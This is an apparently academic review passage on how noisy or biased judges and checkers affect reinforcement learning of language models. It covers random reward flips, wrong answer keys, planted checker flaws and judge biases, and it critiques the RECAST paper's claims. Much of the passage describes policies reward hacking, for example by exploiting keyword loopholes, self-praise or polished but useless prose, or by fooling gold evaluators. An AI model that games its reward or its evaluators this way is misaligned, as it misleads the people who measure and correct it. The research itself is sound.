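Another experiment suggests that maths scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with correct verdicts. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for an answer. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning skills acquired in pretraining. If so, a noisy reward can raise maths scores by encouraging the right habits, even when many of its verdicts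 are wrong. Few types of constraint can be satisfied through such habits alone. A model that begins every letter with a plan may cover more of the requirements, but it still needs correct feedback to learn what counts as a formal tone.

Lv and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, which are closer to RECAST's. They trained policies with reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, and had GPT-4o compare the results on 200 requests. The policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one from the 65% model by about 25%. Guo and colleagues defend noisy judges by noting that reward models with 60–70% agreement have improved behaviour. They may well improve it, but the errors at 65% made the policy much worse than the one from the 85% model. The weaker reward models also gave scores that were closer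 together, so accuracy wasn't the only difference.

### Do more rollouts close the gap?

If noise only slows learning, more computing power should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using grade-school maths problems and two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). They varied the false positive and false negative rates independently from 0% to 50%, and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. They trained each model once with each of the 108 combinations, using one pass through the data and a weak KL penalty.

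More rollouts helped at every noise level, but noisy training still scored below clean training with the same number of rollouts. In curves fitted to the final scores, each doubling of rollouts added about 3.4 points for the larger model and 6.2 for the smaller one. An extra test compared 4 to 64 rollouts, with both kinds of error set to the same rate. The larger model scored higher with 64 rollouts and 30% errors than with 4 rollouts and no errors. Using 16 times as many rollouts can therefore offset a lot of noise, but a team with a more accurate judge could get better results from the same computing power.

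This result is consistent with Rad and colleagues' equation, which already assumes an unlimited number of rollouts. Adding rollouts reduces the scatter around the predicted path but doesn't speed up progress along it. Slower progress requires more steps, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues limited training to one pass through the data because the training reward levelled off well before the end at every noise level. With a KL penalty, the equation predicts such a plateau, at a lower level for a noisier checker.

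Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found, but the support for this is thin. For the larger model, the fitted curve puts 30% false positives about 8.5 points *above* a perfect checker and 30% false negatives about 7.8 points above it. For the smaller model, the order is reversed: 30% false positives lower the result by about six points, and 30% false negatives by about two. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn against reading much into individual settings with one run each.

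The equation would predict this reversal, because false negatives should matter more for a policy that is mostly right, and false positives for one that is mostly wrong. With clean rewards, fitted accuracy is 61% to 68% for the larger model and 40% to 53% for the smaller one, depending on the number of rollouts. With so few runs, the pattern could also be due to chance.

False negatives can also stop the policy from learning anything from a prompt. When the reward is a single yes or no, wrongly rejecting the only correct answer in a group makes every reward zero. *TinyV* (2025) found that correcting a rule-based maths checker's false negatives left fewer groups with all-zero rewards, especially early in training. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

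### Wrong answers that stay wrong

The experiments described so far flipped rewards at random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors tied to particular questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers, so the checker rewarded the same mistake every time a problem came up.

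An earlier study had reported that training on answers marked incorrect worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker failed to recognize some correct answers written in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. A model trained on these scored 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on clean data on three sets of benchmarks, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

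Smaller shares of wrong answers also did harm. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. At 50%, none of five modified algorithms, including one that corrects for known error rates, reliably beat plain GRPO.

The equation for p shows why these errors are so much worse than random flips. When the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, so the FNR for that question is 1. Then

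$$J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-1=-\mathrm{FPR}$$

where the FPR is the share of bad responses that match the wrong key. If the key contains the model's favourite mistake, J is strongly negative and training reinforces that mistake. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong answers as on the right ones, because it was already inclined to give them. The average J over a whole dataset can be comfortably positive while J is negative for a tenth of its questions.

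If the answer key is wrong and the policy never gives that wrong answer, the FPR is zero and so is J. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels *inactive*, because every rollout scores zero and the question has no effect. In a test with 800 problems, accuracy still fell as the share of inactive labels rose. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks before training, and after training it averaged 44.5% with 10% of labels inactive, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%.

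Wrong labels that the policy can match do more damage, but correctly labelled questions offer some protection. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on mislabelled questions at first rose almost as fast as on correctly labelled ones, then fell behind. Questions share one set of weights, so a skill learned on one can help on another, even when that question's reward works against it. In their analysis, the correct answer keeps gaining as long as this spillover outweighs the push from wrong labels.

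The damage varies considerably. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent mistakes. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most of their models stayed close to the result with clean labels, and Qwen models on maths and science kept their gains with up to 70% wrong. Llama models got worse from 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. The result may be milder partly because Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it was able to find the correct answer to every problem it trained on.

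Llama learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, so its training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong labels. The damage was therefore not visible in its reward curve.

Zhu and Kang also found that wrong answers in real data reduce model performance. Of 600 database-query tasks written and labelled by people, 372 had errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks than on corrected ones. These human mistakes are neither random nor copied from the model, and they are probably the closest parallel to a judge that misreads particular instructions.

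Lv and colleagues' flips could hardly build up in this way, because few questions can have come up twice. The 150 steps they show, with a batch size of 128, cover at most about 19,000 of their 57,000 questions. Zhu and Kang went through their data three times with the same wrong answers. They object that random flips are a poor model of practice, because a rule-based checker gives the same response the same verdict every time. A judge at temperature zero is also mostly consistent.

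### Models that improve on random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe the best-known case, from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. By Rad and colleagues' equation, a random reward has a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's improvement mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

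Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to about 20% above or below its old value. The upper limit restrains a token with a probability of 1% but not one at 90%, which can't rise by 20% anyway. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math that includes reasoning in the style of code, which works well on these problems.
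- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Other researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family.

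*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Lv and colleagues also found harm at 50%, where random rewards ruined their Qwen model. The studies differ in prompts, models and clipping, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

A good score after training on noisy verdicts doesn't show that the model learned from them. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are maths. Rad and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing several noise levels with a random reward. Their model gained only 0.6 points with the random reward (J = 0), so the larger gains at higher J probably did come from the verdicts. Guo and colleagues report no run with a random reward, so their results don't show how much of the improvement required a judge.

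### From one verdict to thirteen

Nearly all these experiments gave each response a single verdict, whereas RECAST's reward averages about thirteen. The equation for p extends to one constraint in a list if the policy meets constraints independently. Meeting constraint i raises the expected reward by J_i/K, so the share of responses that violate it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J_i}{K\,\sigma_R}\,\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr]^2$$

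Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the averaged reward, and it is about √K times smaller than the standard deviation of a single verdict. With K = 13 constraints, each one therefore improves about 3.6 times more slowly than it would alone, though all improve at once.

The sign of J now matters separately for each constraint. On the disputed criteria most like RECAST's, GPT-4o's J was about −0.03. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to respect word counts and write formally, raising its average reward, while making no progress on the disputed requirements or slowly unlearning them. Even when the average J is positive, the "rate, not fate" result therefore applies only to constraints whose own J is positive.

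Partial credit removes one problem with false negatives by making it rare for every rollout in a group to score zero. But when a policy meets most of its constraints, the judge has many more chances to make false negatives than false positives. If the policy meets 80% of them and J is 0.8, the noise variance is four times as large when all the random errors are false negatives (an FNR of 20%) as when all are false positives (an FPR of 20%). RECAST's instruction to answer no when in doubt pushes the judge toward false negatives, which add more noise here.

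Errors that the judge repeats are harder to escape. If RECAST's batch size counts prompts, 200 steps go through its 29,939 instructions about 3.4 times. A judge that misunderstands "medically verified items" in one instruction will probably misunderstand it on every pass and for all 16 responses. Its verdicts then resemble Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys more than Lv and colleagues' random flips. The misreading affects only a thirteenth of each reward, but it does so in the same way each time, so a larger batch or a longer run reinforces it along with everything the judge gets right.

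## When do judge errors turn into reward hacking?

Random errors mainly slow learning, as Rad and colleagues showed, because they favour no particular kind of response. Errors that do favour one kind can lead to reward hacking. Suppose the judge of the flood letters accepts any letter with an official-looking reference number at the top as formal, even if the rest is chatty. The policy can then earn the mark for tone by adding a number, which is easier than writing formally.

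### How a rewarded feature spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how any feature of a model's responses changes in one training update. An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor w. If a feature is either present or absent, and a share p of responses have it, their equation reduces to

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar w_{\text{with}}-\bar w_{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

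where the two averages are over responses with the feature and responses without it. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait in a population.

Random errors make the two averages differ only by chance, whereas the judge's bias toward reference numbers always favors the letters that have one. If 5% of letters have a reference number at first, and each update raises the odds of having one by 10%, half of all letters will have one after about 31 updates.

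For a false positive to be exploitable in this way, four things have to hold:

- The policy already produces the feature sometimes. If p is zero, the equation gives no change.
- The gain is consistent. If the judge falls for the feature only half the time, the feature earns half as much.
- The feature costs less reward than it earns. If the reference number pushed letters over the word limit, the lost mark would cancel the gained one.
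- Training runs long enough for small changes to compound.

The third condition concerns measured reward. A feature that ruins the letter can still spread if no correct verdict registers the damage.

A feature can also spread without any judge error, because it happens to occur in good responses. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. A feature that starts out rare can become common in this way, and any judge error that favours it then affects more responses.

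### Flaws planted in an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues tested which checker errors a policy exploits. In each training run, they planted one kind of error in the checker and tracked the true reward separately. The task was adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the exact answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. They used DAPO, a close variant of GRPO, and other variants gave similar results. The table gives the chance that a single response to a new problem is correct (pass@1).

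| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common piece of formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
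| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. It stopped using the formatting that the checker rejected and kept learning. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives were much worse than random ones. When approximate answers were accepted, almost every wrong answer was earning the reward by about step 50. Rewards within a group then rarely differed, and accuracy stayed flat.

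The two keywords had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Their score was 0.6%, compared with 20.6% for the untrained model, so the flaw destroyed an ability the model already had. Gupta and Joshi describe this result as a fall from 85.6%, which is the score of the model trained with the exact checker.

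#### Frequency and true quality

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. They measured two things before training. One was how often the phrase appeared. The other was its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage of responses containing the phrase when the exact checker does the scoring. A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others in their group. These four phrases show the main patterns:

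| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |

With correct verdicts, the final reward was about 0.9. When the judge wrongly rewarded a common phrase associated with bad answers, training collapsed, and the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt. A rarer phrase associated with bad answers faded before the policy could exploit it, because the true reward was already making it less frequent. Phrases associated with good answers spread even when they were rarer, because both the true reward and the judge's error reinforced them, and they led to a plateau.

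Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the loss follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't rank the four phrases by loss. It is slightly negative for "let me verify", which did almost no harm, and positive for the two phrases that led to losses of about 20 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the patterns above but don't propose a product, and they tested only phrases that initially appeared in 5% to 15% of responses.

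The starting frequency matters a lot. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that had ruined the two base models did not affect it.

#### Errors that occur only some of the time

When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time instead of always, the damage was much smaller. Qwen began to collapse and recovered after about step 100, but ended below the result of clean training. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training was close to normal. The plateaus from "Certainly" and from approximate answers were also milder when the errors were less frequent.

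Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage is too low when the error occurs half the time. But the exact checker determines that advantage, so it doesn't depend on the faulty checker's error rate. A likelier explanation is that correct answers compete with the false reward. A code-like response is nearly always wrong, so at a 50% error rate its average reward is about 0.5. A policy that learns to add correctly soon gets more than that. At an 80% error rate, the false reward stays competitive for much longer.

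This gives some protection when a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, provided the policy can learn the real task. It gives less protection on constraints the policy rarely meets.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much a checker harmed training. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and halved its range, so that it accepted only answers on one side of the correct value. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided error probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

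### Which flaw does a policy find first?

LLM judges sometimes approve empty or formulaic responses, and Gupta and Joshi report cases in which policies collapsed onto such responses during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether developers could predict the flaw that a policy will exploit first. Their judges compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer, and they measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer. They then calculated the *exposure* of each kind:

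$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per training step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that are of this kind, and FPR is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such responses in only 19 of 174,760 samples, and training it without intervention led to no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to produce each kind at a low rate, between 0.3% and 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of response to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, so auditing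 the judge alone would have identified the wrong flaw in the other six.

Exposure also predicted when hacking took hold. This happened after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the exploited response, so a flaw with twice the exposure took about half as many steps to be hacked. These reward counts depend on the batch size and learning rate and will differ in other set-ups.

A flaw can have high exposure and still not spread. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a feature gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average response. In one run, the judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time and the starting policy's responses 26% of the time, and the exploit stayed flat. A refined score accounts for this:

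$$\frac{\hat p\,(\mathrm{FPR}-q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. It separated exploited from unexploited flaws somewhat better than exposure did.

The comparison within the group also explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On hard problems the judges accepted about a fifth of responses at first, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

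In several runs, another kind of response later replaced the first exploit because the judge accepted the new kind even more often. Once a group consists mostly of one exploit, its average acceptance rate is high, so only a kind of response that the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

The evidence comes from one small policy, which the researchers had fine-tuned to have bad habits, and from responses that are absurd as answers. Newer judges reject most of these responses. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted only one kind on more than 1% of problems (1.5%), so they didn't train a policy against that judge. For tone, style or helpfulness, judges' remaining flaws are probably preferences for features of ordinary responses, such as length or polish, which a policy can produce without special fine-tuning.

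### Biases planted in LLM judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied preferences of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of open-ended tasks, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. One judge scored each response from 0 to 1 against its rubric. A second judge checked only for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The researchers trained the policy on the sum and tracked the two parts separately.

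They tested four features on each dataset: particular words, friendly closing phrases, a fixed format and self-praise (statements that the response is good). Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. They counted it as starting at the step when the bonus had become a clear part of the average reward and the feature was common among top-scoring responses.

| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
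|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. The policy was quickest to exploit features that were about equally common in both, and slowest to exploit self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful responses. This fits the results for three-word phrases, where real success made some features more common and others less common.

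In the two settings without hacking, the features were friendly closings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think hacking didn't occur because these features were rare, and that the model might have found them with longer training, but they didn't test that.

Hacking usually spread fast once it began. In five of the six settings, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

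The hacked models also did worse at their tasks than the model trained without a planted bias. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the three hacked models scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for the model trained without the bias. On HealthBench, the model that learned self-praise fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The other two hacked models scored slightly above that starting point but below the 47.4 from training without the bias.

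A planted bonus of 0.5 is six and a half times what one of 13 constraints is worth, much larger than most flaws in a constraint reward would be. Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. For particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For the fixed format, it began at steps 316, 301 and 262. Smaller bonuses delayed hacking in both cases but didn't prevent it, though nobody has tested one as small as 1/13.

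### A flaw in one constraint out of thirteen

A flaw that affects only one of 13 constraints can raise the reward by at most 1/13, or 0.077. In any one letter, independent noise from a judge with 10% error rates (0.083) can easily hide that gain.

The usual gain is smaller still, because the judge would have passed many of these letters anyway. Let a be the chance of a yes on tone with the reference number and b the chance without it. The gain is then

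$$\frac{a-b}{K}$$

If the policy writes formally 80% of the time, the judge passes 74% of letters without the number. Including a number that guarantees a yes raises the reward by 0.26/13, or 0.020. If the policy writes formally only 20% of the time, the gain is 0.057. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploiting the flaw raises the reward most when the policy rarely meets the constraint honestly. A policy that always writes formally still gains a little, because the number prevents false negatives.

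Averaging over constraints makes this gain small, but training repeats it in every group. Suppose 5% of the letters in the earlier batch's 819 rollouts with a tone constraint have a reference number. The average reward of letters with the number is 0.020 higher, and the chance variation in that difference is also about 0.020, so one step gives only a weak push toward including the number. Over 200 steps, even if the share of letters with a reference number stayed at 5%, the accumulated push would be about 14 times as large as the accumulated chance variation. The large batches that cancel random errors also make this gain larger relative to chance variation.

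Noise can hide a flaw that is confined to a single instruction. RECAST's three or four passes through the data would produce only about 54 rollouts for that instruction, and the push from a feature in 5% of them would be only a quarter as large as the chance variation. Flaws that affect types of constraint that recur across the data are therefore more worrying. *Rubric Dropout* makes this point about generic criteria, such as a demand for good organisation. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies the judge, every prompt with that criterion reinforces writing one.

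Averaging does limit the damage from a flaw in one constraint, but for a different reason than Guo and colleagues give. If the reference number caused the letter to break other constraints, the judge would usually mark them as failed. At these error rates, each broken constraint lowers the expected reward by 0.8/13, or 0.062. The largest possible gain, 0.077, outweighs one broken constraint but not two. But in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a single verdict determined the entire reward, so the code-like responses lost no reward for being wrong.

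The most likely result is therefore that one constraint stops improving. Once every letter has a reference number, the judge passes them all on tone, and tone has no further effect on training. The policy can become chattier again without losing reward, while the other twelve constraints keep improving. Harm to qualities that no constraint covers isn't limited in this way. For example, residents might receive letters with invented reference numbers, and the reward wouldn't fall.

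The limit is also looser if several constraints overlap. RECAST has separate constraint types for tone, emotion and style, and one turn of phrase could satisfy all three. Exploiting a judge flaw that affects three of 13 constraints can raise the reward by up to 0.23, nearly three times the noise in a single reward.

### A flaw that sways every verdict

Some features could influence the judge on every constraint, such as the polished official prose that makes vague advice look usable. If a feature raises the chance of a yes by the same amount on each constraint, the average reward rises by that amount too:

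$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(a_i-b_i)=a-b$$

Averaging doesn't dilute a flaw that affects every constraint, because the number of constraints cancels out. Polish that makes a yes five percentage points more likely on every constraint raises the expected reward by 0.05, more than twice the gain from a guaranteed yes on tone in the earlier example.

Longer constraint lists make such a flaw easier for training to find, because they reduce the independent noise around it. For a policy that meets 80% of its constraints, a feature that guarantees a yes on everything raises the average reward by 0.26 at any list length. That gain is 0.9 times the noise in a reward with one constraint, 3.1 times with 13, and 4.7 times with 30. Guo and colleagues' averaging argument doesn't apply to such a flaw, because it covers only uncorrelated errors.

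Wang and colleagues' planted biases added a bonus to the response's whole score rather than to its score on one constraint. Their six successes are therefore better evidence about judges that generally favor some style than about a judge that misreads tone.

RECAST's rule-based checks offer partial protection because a response can't pass a word-count check through style alone. These checks determine about 36% of the reward for an average instruction, so a response that fooled the judge completely but failed every rule-based check would earn 0.64. A policy that honestly meets 80% of its constraints earns about 0.76 and would get less reward if it switched to fooling the judge. A policy that meets fewer than about two thirds of its constraints would get more, which is another reason to worry about hard instructions.

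The rule-based checks give less protection against a policy that keeps passing them while exploiting the judge's errors. A letter with the right length, opening and keywords but polished, useless advice would get a reward of about 0.93. Reward hacking in a system like RECAST's would therefore probably produce fluent letters of the right length, which are harder to recognise as failures than gibberish.

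Guo and colleagues argue that serious harm would have shown up in training, but they stopped after 200 steps. In three of the six cases of hacking that Wang and colleagues report, the hacking began later than that. When rewards were averaged over rubric criteria, a stronger judge's scores peaked near step 240 in one of *Rubric Dropout*'s experiments and at step 200 in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*'s training with the weak judge. Step counts don't carry over exactly between set-ups with different batch sizes and learning rates, but a run that was going to go wrong later could easily have improved steadily for its first 200 steps.

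## What happened when models were trained on judged constraints?

Guo and colleagues end their argument with their own training runs, where they report "steady improvements" in how often the policy met the judged constraints, but their published scores support a weaker claim.

### RECAST's gains were on rule-checked constraints

Guo and colleagues tested their models on the same tasks at four levels of difficulty, with 5, 10, 15 and all the available constraints. At each level they recorded how often a response met all the judged constraints, all the rule-checked ones, and all of both. GPT-4o, their default evaluator, decided whether a response met the judged constraints. Reinforcement learning raised the average of these twelve scores, their main result, from 30.54 to 31.96 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.25 to 32.33 for Qwen2.5-7B. In each case, training started from the model they had already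 fine-tuned on RECAST-30K.

Averaging each measure over the four levels shows where the gains came from.

| Responses that meet | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judged constraints | 70.0% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| All rule-checked constraints | 12.5% | 15.0% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| All constraints | 9.1% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 10.1% |

Averaged across levels, the share of responses that met every judged constraint did not change in either model. At individual levels, it changed by between −2.5 and +1.5 points, and these changes happen to cancel exactly. The headline average rose because the policy got better at the constraints that programs check.

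All these differences are small, and so are the samples. Nearly every score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 instructions per level. At that size, chance alone could easily move a score of 70% by three points. The real effect on the judged constraints could therefore be a small gain or a small loss.

Guo and colleagues also tracked one run during training. The share of responses that met all the judged constraints was 54.0% at the start, 57.5% at step 100 and 55.5% at step 200. The first and last figures are identical to Qwen's scores on the hardest test level, so they probably come from the same measurement and aren't separate evidence. On 200 instructions, the net gain of 1.5 points would be three responses. The share that met all the rule-checked constraints rose from 4.8% to 5.8% over the first 150 steps and then jumped to 10.9%.

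They also list a "model-based reward" and a "rule-based reward" for the same steps, without defining either. Neither can be the average share of constraints satisfied on the same responses. Responses that satisfy every constraint count as 1 in that average, so it can't be lower than the proportion of such responses. Yet the model-based reward starts at 0.411 when 54.0% of responses meet all the judged constraints, and the rule-based reward starts at 0.011 when 4.8% meet all the rule-checked ones. The rewards may come from other instructions or measure something else. Whatever it measures, the model-based reward rose to 0.445 at step 100 and then fell to 0.415, which is hard to describe as steady improvement.

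Guo and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning the easy judged constraints first and the harder rule-checked ones later. A rough calculation gives this some support, since it suggests that the policy had much more left to learn from the rules. An instruction on the hardest level has at least 15 constraints, of which about ten need a judge. If the verdicts are independent, meeting all ten 54% of the time takes a pass rate of about 94% on each, while meeting all five or so rule-checked constraints 5% of the time corresponds to a pass rate below 60% on each.

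But judge errors obscure the remaining differences most when the pass rate is high. Pass rates on the judged constraints may have stopped improving because the policy already satisfied them nearly every time, or because the judge kept missing the remaining failures. The test can't distinguish these two cases because another language model graded it.

Results on other benchmarks are more encouraging. FollowBench tests constraints on content, situation, style, format and examples, many of which need a judge. Reinforcement learning raised the share of FollowBench instructions that the models followed completely from 57.10% to 61.76% for Llama and from 59.60% to 63.23% for Qwen. The gains were smaller on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. Llama gained 1.05 points and Qwen 0.63, or about six and three prompts. So the models probably learned something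 about judged constraints that the RECAST test did not detect.

### What a run without a control can show

RECAST's results make it unlikely that noise from the judge is catastrophic. The judge decided nearly two thirds of the reward, and the policy still improved on constraints that were checked without a judge. But the results don't show whether the noise did any harm. Guo and colleagues didn't run a version with extra errors injected into the verdicts, so we don't know how far 31.96 is from what a perfect judge would have produced.

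If the language model used to evaluate judged constraints has the same weakness as the training judge, a policy that exploits the weakness looks like a success. A stronger evaluator doesn't necessarily solve this. Gupta and Joshi describe *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the "gold" judge used to measure true quality, and they reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

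Guo and colleagues' comparison with human preferences is also weaker than it looks. They cite two papers for the claim that 60–70% agreement has been enough. Tyen and colleagues (2024) wrote about a different subject, finding and correcting errors in reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote about preference training, but their paper's subtitle is "When better reward models don't yield better language models". If more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models, an agreement figure can't establish that noise is harmless, whether it is 65% or 90%. The two percentages also measure different things. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so even an excellent preference model can't agree with all of them.

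### A test where the true answers are known

Dash and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They used an LLM judge on constraints that programs can check, such as length, keywords and formatting. The judge supplied the whole reward, and the programs served only as the reference check.

Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, was trained on 56,339 prompts for 500 steps, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, usually five to eight. During training, an open-weight judge, either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, answered each question separately for every response, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

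The untrained policy scored 73.89 on IFEval. Training raised the score to 84.20 with the smaller judge and 85.00 with the larger one, while training directly on the programs' results raised it to 88.92. The smaller judge therefore produced about 69% of the improvement from the programs' results, and the larger judge about 74%.

These judges were far from accurate. Their error rates on the untrained policy's responses, given earlier, amount to a J of 0.59 for the smaller judge and 0.57 for the larger. Dash and colleagues didn't remeasure the rates later in training. The larger judge had a slightly lower J, and the policy trained with it scored 0.8 points higher, but that difference is too small to interpret. The researchers also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, which probably raises all the scores a little.

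#### Bad questions cost more than bad answers

Judged rewards differ from exact ones because both the judge and the model that writes the checklist make mistakes. The checklist may omit a constraint, combine two in one question or add one that isn't in the prompt. Dash and colleagues separated the two sources of error by changing the checklist and the judge independently. They compared the policies after 200 steps, when the policy trained on the programs' verdicts had reached 87.20.

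| Who wrote the checklist | gpt-oss-20b as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| Nobody (the true constraints) | 85.90 | 86.58 |

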